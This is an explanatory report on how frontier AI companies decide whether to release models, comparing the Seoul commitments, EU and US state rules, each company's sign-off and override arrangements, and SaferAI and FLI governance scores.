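# Outside assessments of how frontier AI companies govern release decisions

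## The 2024 Seoul pledge and the steps of a release decision

The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Since 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how the company tests for severe risks, what safeguards it requires and who decides. Outside groups compare these policies and how companies act on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compares the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, and SaferAI, another non-profit, scores how companies manage risk.

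These assessments repeatedly examine the release decision, the choice of whether to make a model available outside the company. It is often hard to tell from a company's framework who can still approve a release, and who can block it, when the company's own tests show danger. This is partly because several people take part in the decision at different stages and with different kinds of power.

### The steps of a release decision

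Frameworks differ, but most release decisions follow a similar sequence. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a capability moves through thresholds, tests, safeguard design and internal review before the company publicly discloses part of it.

The sequence starts with **capability tests**, which measure whether a model can do things that could lead to severe harm. The company compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it decided in advance would require stronger protection. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds concerns a model that gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Tests range from question sets to uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. METR notes that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied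 how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers also need to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address this.

Results do not always fall clearly on one side of a threshold, so someone has to judge what a borderline result means for release. For example, OpenAI described versions of its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

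Staff then write a **safeguards report**, which describes the protections around the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting early access to vetted users and securing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. In the report, staff also argue that these protections reduce the danger to a level the framework allows. The remaining danger is called the residual risk, and most hard release decisions depend on how large it is.

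During **internal review**, people inside the company check the test results and the safeguards report, and may ask for more work on either. They then make a **recommendation** to leadership, which can include conditions, such as releasing the model only to a small group of customers at first. The next step is **sign-off**, the formal approval required for release, which may come from the chief executive, another named executive or a committee.

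**Board oversight** can mean that directors approve the release beforehand, or only that they receive a report about it. The last step is **publication**, usually of a system card or model card, which summarises the tests and safeguards. Most outsiders learn about the process only at this stage, after the company has made its decision and chosen what to disclose.

In practice, a company may merge review and recommendation, and a model that does poorly at review can go back to the first step.

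### Advising, approving, overruling and auditing

A framework may describe a committee or an executive as "responsible for safety" without making clear what powers they have. Four are easy to confuse.

An adviser gives a view that the decision-maker may reject. If leadership can decline a safety committee's recommendation, the committee only advises, however senior its members are. An approver's consent is required for a release, so withholding it stops the release. Advisers and approvers can have the same title and may read the same evidence in the same meeting, and the difference in their powers shows only when they object.

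An executive override is the power of a chief executive or leadership team to decide against the company's safety reviewers. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked the company to remove this power. An approver has a real veto only if nobody above them can reverse a refusal. Overruling can also favour caution, as when a board blocks a release that the chief executive wants.

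An audit checks whether a company's controls work and whether people followed them. In an internal audit, the checking is done by staff who are independent of the decision-makers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this kind of assurance has had comparatively little attention, while external evaluations and safety frameworks have multiplied. If an auditor finds that a company skipped its own review, the finding can embarrass the company or lead to a penalty, but the power to audit does not include the power to stop a release.

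### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the first international pledge to touch on how AI companies govern release decisions. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed, and each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The two governments' official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

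Under Outcome 1, on managing risk, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, say what they will do if a model reaches them, and keep improving their methods. The strongest commitment is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

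Outcome 2, on accountability, contains a single commitment. Companies will adhere to everything in Outcome 1, and to do so they will develop and continuously review their internal governance frameworks and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Under Outcome 3, on transparency, companies will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where the information would increase risk or is commercially sensitive. They will share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and each company's adherence to its framework.

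The pledge does not require a company to create any particular role or specify who must make the release decision, so a company could satisfy Outcome 2 by giving sign-off to the executive whose product is waiting to launch. It also requires no independent veto. A company may go ahead if "they assess" that residual risk would stay below the threshold, so it judges its own model against a threshold it also sets, possibly with input from governments and other trusted actors. Because the last commitment includes the words "if at all", a company can meet it by stating that no outsider is involved. There is no penalty for breaking the pledge and no body to rule on whether a company has done so. Governments do have other ways to stop a model. FLI recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, using export controls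 unrelated to the pledge.

Supporters of the commitments mostly acknowledged these limits. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the pledge to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge and said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

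### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The table shows the situation in December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and the original list of signatories.

| | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
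| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The number of companies that met the deadline depends on what counts as meeting it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen companies against the deadline of 10 February 2025 and concluded that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, including those of Meta and xAI, which Midas judged to have fallen short. The results differ because METR records that a document exists, and states that listing it is not an endorsement, while Midas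 also judged the content.

METR's count was still twelve in December 2025. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to publish, but it had little visible effect on the rest after it passed. FLI, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, likewise found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. Its index does not cover the four other companies in the table's bottom row. It does grade two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the pledge.

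A published framework may also contain weak commitments. All twelve documents in METR's comparison address accountability, but METR sets a low bar by counting stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, while those from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA do not. The Seoul text also lets companies rewrite their frameworks if they explain the change publicly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, revised it twice in April and once in May, and then issued version 3.4. Some changes are substantive. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul promise not to deploy in the extreme case contains no exception for competition.

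### Rules that build on the pledge

Legislators have since turned parts of the pledge into legal duties. Rules in the European Union and California already apply, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

Europe's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with its requirements for advanced models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code covers severe risks in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they hold it back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The determination must include a safety margin to allow for abilities that tests missed and safeguards that users get round. As with the Seoul pledge, the company writes the criteria and applies them.

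Measure 8.1 goes much further into the organisation than Outcome 2 did. It asks companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk management, for managing the risks themselves, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has complied if:

- a board committee or an independent body oversees the process;
- the executives who run research or products manage the risks;
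- a different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, monitors them; and
- a head of internal audit or someone similar reports to the board on whether the system works.

This constrains companies by separating the monitor from the product side, but it gives the monitor no veto, and a company may allocate the responsibilities differently if its structure calls for it. The Code also doesn't specify who signs off. It requires a company to explain how it decided to proceed in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office receives that report almost without redactions, while the public may see only a summary, so the AI Office can verify much more than other outsiders can.

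CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and that its value depends on wide adoption. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

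California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the company weighs risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the process. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

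The duty to comply gives legal weight to what a company writes about its own decisions. If a framework names an approver and the company releases a model without that approval, it may have broken the law. Critics have already alleged one breach of SB 53. The duty may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since one that names no approver is easier to follow. An earlier version of the bill would have introduced independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped them in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis.

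New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and copies New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same 2028 start date for the duty to publish a framework.

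The Illinois audit may prove the most useful of these measures to outsiders. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, have no financial conflict of interest, and assess the company's internal controls. Wilson Sonsini notes that the company must hand over unredacted versions of its published documents and that the public will be able to read a redacted report. But neither Illinois nor any of the other jurisdictions specifies who must approve a release. The auditor could properly conclude that a company complied even if its chief executive overruled the safety reviewers, as long as the company's framework allowed this and the chief executive followed the process it describes.

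## Who signs off at each company, according to METR and FLI

METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, compares companies' frameworks mainly by quoting them. *Common Elements* sorts passages from the twelve published frameworks under nine headings, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment, and accountability. Under each heading, METR explains why the element matters and usually adds the matching passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. A table shows which frameworks contain each element. METR does not score the companies or judge whether a passage is adequate.

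All twelve frameworks count as addressing accountability, but this reveals little about who controls a release, because very different texts qualify.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four managers rather than company directors: the General Counsel, the Head of Technology Risk, the Chief Responsible AI Officer and the Head of Responsible AI. They review safety protocols and risk assessments, check whether the most capable models comply with the framework, and take serious breaches to the Executive Leadership Committee. An outsider can tell who is responsible, but the passage METR quotes includes no requirement that they approve a release.

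xAI has no comparable body. It refers to "designating risk owners" without identifying any, and then lists steps it could take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe. It "may" notify law enforcement, "may" revoke users' access, "may" temporarily shut down a system and "may" review the event afterwards. xAI could do none of these things and still comply with its framework. The steps also deal with emergencies, not with the decision to release a model.

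Google DeepMind's entry has even less on internal control. The only passage METR quotes under accountability is about telling governments, and possibly other organisations, when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk.

### Five companies compared

FLI asks narrower questions, recording separately for each company who makes decisions, who advises and challenges, who audits and who oversees. The table below is based on those records, which run to 3 June 2026, updated with Anthropic's revised framework of July 2026. By June, three of the five companies had replaced the framework versions that METR had quoted six months earlier.

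| Company and framework | Who advises | Who approves | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts and staff reviewers, usually with outside experts | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
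| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, with no body named | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed | Chief AI Officer | Nobody named |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The last column covers only powers that the frameworks set out. A board can usually instruct or dismiss a chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't mention that power.

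### Anthropic

Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report, published every three to six months, which describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why it is going ahead with them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft the report and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it.

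FLI, which read version 3.2, attributes this final determination to the chief executive alone. Version 3.4 gives it to both the chief executive and the RSO, and the changelog records no change on this point. If both must approve, the RSO can block a release by refusing, but the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. It is also hard to tell from outside whether an RSO could keep refusing in practice if the chief executive wanted to release.

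The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects a majority of the directors, normally receive the decision after the two executives have made it. Both must approve the Risk Report only when an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose, plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. In that argument, Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high but that its own models add little to it.

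Requiring more approval here is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure could use the marginal risk argument to justify almost any release. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, so the chief executive and the RSO may in effect choose whether to ask for approval. The rule applies to Risk Reports, which don't accompany every release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't expressly require the board or the LTBT to approve it.

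In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi read the new policy as giving executives, the board and the LTBT "veto points" on big capability advances. The policy's text supports this reading for the board and the LTBT only in the marginal-risk case. FLI also found it unclear whether either body could veto an ordinary decision.

The approval rule probably dates from version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, because the changelog lists nothing like it for the four later revisions. Before that, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which left less room for arguments about marginal risk.

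According to Anthropic's list of revisions, version 3.2 gave the LTBT regular briefings in April 2026, along with the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish their view of its reasoning. If the LTBT doesn't request a review, one is required only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the LTBT consider the report.

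Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff who hold regular clearance, as before. The others receive a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. FLI describes this check as a positive change from previous commitments, but METR quotes the same promise from version 2.2, issued in May 2025.

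### OpenAI

OpenAI separates the adviser from the approver more clearly than the other four companies. According to FLI, its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with members from different parts of the company, first reads a report on the model's capabilities. The SAG may find that the model is below the capability threshold, find that it has crossed the threshold and call for safeguards, or ask for deeper testing. It later reviews a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

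Under the framework's rules on decision-making, the SAG only advises on the release itself, but some of the framework's other wording makes it sound more powerful. In the passages METR quotes, the SAG "reviews and approves" threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI refers to the SAG "making its decision on the safety of a deployment".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision or require a different course. None of the other four frameworks gives anyone such an explicit power to overrule management. This power is weaker than a right of approval, because a release can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. It is therefore most useful if the committee hears about a decision before launch and learns whether leadership rejected the SAG's advice.

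Outsiders may never learn of such a rejection. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for a major deployment, but it does not list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will publish. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they are better able than the public to notice an executive override.

These arrangements may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of the framework's two levels and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. The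 company was still using the Preparedness Framework to make that judgement.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI insists the team remains. The SAG depends on reports that other staff prepare, so if OpenAI did lose testing expertise, the SAG's advice would be less reliable even though its formal role stayed the same.

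### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind allows an external release only after the "appropriate governance function" decides that the residual risk is acceptable. If the model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds, that function must also consider a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. FLI found no role that the company's framework explicitly identifies as the decision-maker.

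In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave three examples of the corporate governance bodies that reviewed and approved plans for responding when a model reached a threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was implementing the framework. Google DeepMind dropped the three names in version 3.0, and in the passage on updates that METR quotes, it refers only to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

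The councils may still exist and make the same decisions as before. But without their names, an outsider has little to check and would find it harder to show that the company had skipped a required approval. Google DeepMind does write that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, which closely follows the wording of the EU's Code of Practice, but the framework does not say who is responsible for what.

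Whoever decides also has wide discretion. Under version 3.0, for example, the company could secure a model's weights below the level it recommends if it judged the protection adequate, perhaps because other models with similar capabilities had the same level of security.

### Meta

Meta's framework has become more specific about who decides. Under the July 2025 version, "a leadership team" would ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. The April 2026 version keeps these three options but gives the choice to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk. Elsewhere it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Chief AI Officer probably has the final say, because the director reports to that officer.

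The change gives outsiders a particular executive to hold responsible, but many of the checks also depend on that executive. According to FLI, the Chief AI Officer oversees the design and operation of the whole process for testing models and applying safeguards, and also approves the result. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but their reports go to the Chief AI Officer and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance function.

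That governance function periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and whether product teams comply. The board of directors oversees regulatory compliance more generally. The framework does not explicitly give either the power to stop a release.

### xAI

xAI's framework links deployment to benchmark results and allows the company to restrict some functions to trusted users. But the company also writes that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". FLI takes this to mean that a bad result may not automatically stop a deployment.

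Most companies leave some room for judgement in borderline cases, but xAI's framework doesn't identify who makes that judgement, who advises them or who oversees the outcome. If xAI released a model despite a bad test result, an outsider could not tell from the framework who allowed it or whether they had the authority to.

### Contrasts at other companies

Some companies that FLI does not grade are clearer about who decides. In the framework passages that METR quotes, Microsoft gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive a recommendation with arguments that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. Microsoft also places the process under independent internal audit and board oversight. FLI found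 no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and the audits in OpenAI's framework cover security controls, not release decisions.

Amazon leaves the release decision to its "senior leadership", much as Meta used to. When a model crosses a critical threshold, the testing team tells the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The executive whose team built the model is therefore among the first to be told, and may also help decide if "senior leadership" includes that role.

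At Cohere, the chief executive delegates final authority to the chief scientist. This makes it unusually clear who signs off but provides little independence, because a chief executive can normally take that authority back and a chief scientist is unlikely to be detached from the research behind a model.

Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, only Naver, a South Korean company, routinely gives its board the final decision. Staff from different teams discuss possible risks at its Future AI Center, a working group decides which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee decides what to do about them. However, if the working group sees no serious problem with a model, the board may never consider its release.

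## How SaferAI and FLI grade executive override and independence

SaferAI scores the twelve frameworks that METR compares, and FLI grades nine companies on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic comes first in both assessments, and both criticise companies for leaving it unclear who has the final say over a release.

### SaferAI's governance scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025, later revised), scores companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest standard.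 Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. SaferAI's 2024 ratings also counted system cards and research papers, but these may describe something a company did once, and large companies publish more of them. When only the text counts, though, a company with careful but undocumented reviews scores badly, and one that ignores its own strong commitments scores well. The team acknowledges this and adds that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

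On governance, Anthropic scores 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. The median for all twelve companies is 20%. The peer ceiling, which is what a company would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion, is 75%.

That gap of 55 points is the widest in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, and that most AI companies have not adopted them. They also offer a less hopeful explanation, which is that companies outside the leading five, which hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. One of these companies, G42, comes second on governance with 38%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

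### How OpenAI's 35% is made up

The governance part has six headings, each with its own weight. The criteria under a heading count equally.

| Heading and weight | OpenAI's score on each criterion | Average | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making, 25% | Go/no-go rules 75%, escalation of incidents 25%, risk owners 10%, management risk committee 0% | 28% | 6.9 |
| Advice and challenge, 20% | Advisory committee 90%, risk tracking 75%, risk reporting 75%, challenge to management 50%, executive risk officer 0%, central risk team 0% | 48% | 9.7 |
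| Audit, 20% | External audit 50%, internal audit 0% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight, 20% | Board committee 90%, body outside the board 0% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture, 10% | Tone from the top 25%, speaking up 25%, risk culture 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Transparency, 5% | Reporting on risks 75%, reporting on governance 75%, sharing information 10% | 53% | 2.7 |

A summary table in the study's appendix lists OpenAI at 39% instead, mainly because of higher scores for escalation and external audit. It also lists Google DeepMind at 12% and xAI at 19%. The order of the five companies stays the same.

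OpenAI loses marks on challenge to management because its framework lets leadership "make decisions without the SAG's participation". Leadership does not always have to ask for the SAG's advice, which goes further than being able to reject it.

Executive override still lowers OpenAI's score very little. Challenge to management is worth at most 3.3 points of the governance score. If OpenAI gave the SAG a binding veto and SaferAI raised that mark from 50% to 100%, the total would rise by less than two points, to about 37%. An internal audit function with full marks would add ten points. None of the 65 criteria directly measures whether anyone outside the leadership can block a release, so readers have to look for this in the individual criteria and SaferAI's published reasoning for each.

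### Clear procedures, little independent challenge

Many companies explain how they will decide whether to proceed, but few give anyone an independent position from which to object. Go/no-go rules are the strongest part of decision-making across the industry. Six companies score 75% for them, and only xAI and Cohere score as low as 10%. Seven companies score 10% or less for challenge to management, and none scores above 50%. Seven companies score 0% for internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver score more than 25% for a board committee that oversees risk.

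Outside checks are weak too. All twelve companies score 0% for committing to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and wrote that it "may" give those teams unredacted versions of its publications.

Some of the higher scores reflect the existence of a role more than its independence. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). SaferAI's standard calls for a risk officer who makes sure the process runs properly but does not own the risk. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the RSO also approved deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the RSO was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

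The low scores also need careful interpretation, since xAI scores higher than Google DeepMind even though xAI's framework doesn't identify who makes the release decision. Most of the difference comes from culture, where xAI scores 58% and Google DeepMind scores 12%. xAI's culture score is partly due to its promise to protect whistleblowers.

### FLI's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The reviewers read public documents, benchmark results and survey answers, and each chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. FLI averaged their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

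Authority over releases comes under the Safety Frameworks domain, where risk governance is one of four indicators. The Governance and Accountability domain instead covers the company's legal structure and mandate, and its other three indicators cover whistleblowing.

| Company | SaferAI governance score | Framework SaferAI scored | FLI: Safety Frameworks | FLI: Governance and Accountability | Framework FLI graded |
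|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Version 2.2 | B- | B | Version 3.2 |
| OpenAI | 35% | Version 2 | C+ | C | Version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | Version 3.0 | C | C- | Version 3.1 |
| Meta | 15% | 2025 version | C- | D+ | Version 2 |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | D | F | August 2025 |

Of the other four companies, Z.ai received a D- for Safety Frameworks and an F for Governance and Accountability. Alibaba Cloud received a D- in both categories, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F in both.

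SaferAI's scores are older, and those for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe frameworks the companies have since replaced. The scores are easier to compare with the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, because FLI's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the same framework versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Reviewers for FLI's winter 2025 index complained that companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight.

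Readers can recalculate OpenAI's 35% from the marks SaferAI publishes, but no one outside FLI can recalculate Google DeepMind's C or tell how much it reflects release authority. The grade may depend more on how the company identifies risks.

FLI's written advice is more useful here than its grades. FLI asks OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It tells Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. It also says it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment "independently of executive leadership".

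According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several prominent researchers who share that concern, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Five of the nine companies answered FLI's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so reviewers had less information about four of the five lowest-graded companies.

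Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, and objected to a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a fair criticism of private release decisions in general, but Mistral still needs sign-off for its own releases, especially because a company can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

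### The case against executive override

Stelling and colleagues base their case on commercial pressure. Other high-risk industries keep a "structural separation between risk assessors and decision-makers" so that the wish to sell a product does not override safety concerns. Most AI companies have documented no equivalent, a gap that Stelling and colleagues expect to matter more as capabilities and competition increase. A reviewer whose pay and position do not depend on the launch has less reason to read a borderline test result favourably than a chief executive whose company loses customers to a rival each week.

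FLI also found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If FLI is right, outsiders have little reason to assume that an executive will use an override well.

### The case for discretion

Companies defend discretion partly by arguing that the science is too uncertain for anyone to write a rule today that will lead to the right decision about next year's model. OpenAI's framework treats any single test of what a model can do as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits the company to reassessing its tests as methods change.

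Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's essay on version 3 of Anthropic's policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a finding would automatically stop a project, staff have a reason to avoid making it. Anthropic's policy has become less rigid. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the old version tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause, which version 3.0 removed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

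There is also an argument for making one person answer for the result, so that nobody can attribute the decision to a committee if a release goes wrong. OpenAI makes its chief executive, or a person they designate, responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks".

Most of this supports flexible judgement, which doesn't require executive override. A safety committee with a veto could also weigh uncertain evidence case by case. If tests tend to understate what a model can do, uncertainty is a reason for more caution than the results suggest, and so a weak reason to go ahead against the reviewers' advice. Karnofsky's worry does apply to a veto to some extent, because staff may feel pressure to soften a bad report if they know it could block a launch.

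One objection to letting a committee refuse a release is hard to answer: the committee then shares responsibility for the outcome with executives, and each side may blame the other. SaferAI's criteria suggest a compromise in which one executive is responsible for the risk and another has the authority to challenge their decisions. This keeps responsibility clear, but the responsible executive can still go ahead after hearing the challenge.

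Stelling and colleagues point out a weakness in the competitive argument. If every company measures its risk against its rivals, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them.

### Would a veto for the Safety Advisory Group work?

FLI's advice to OpenAI would give the SAG the power to approve decisions instead of only advising on them. But OpenAI describes the SAG as a group of its own leaders, who presumably depend on the chief executive for their positions. A chief executive who can replace them can eventually get the decision they want.

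A veto for the SAG would probably still help. OpenAI's leadership can currently reject the SAG's recommendation, or act without one, and stay within the framework. If the SAG had a veto, leadership would have to persuade it, replace some of its members or break the company's published rules. Replacing members would take time, and other employees would notice. Breaking the rules could expose OpenAI to a penalty under California's SB 53.

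The veto would be stronger if SAG members served fixed terms and only the board could remove them. OpenAI would also have to require leadership to consult the SAG, or the veto would apply only when leadership chose to do so. Reporting every refusal to the board's Safety and Security Committee would also help, because the committee can already review leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither may know when a decision needs review.

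### The November 2026 release pause

Executives can also use their discretion to hold a model back. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

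Amodei's decision to wait is good evidence that chief executives don't always give in to commercial pressure, because Anthropic had filed to go public a month earlier and had strong reasons to keep launching products. It is much weaker evidence in favor of executive override. Critics object to executives releasing a model against their reviewers' advice, and Amodei could still have waited if safety staff had held a veto.

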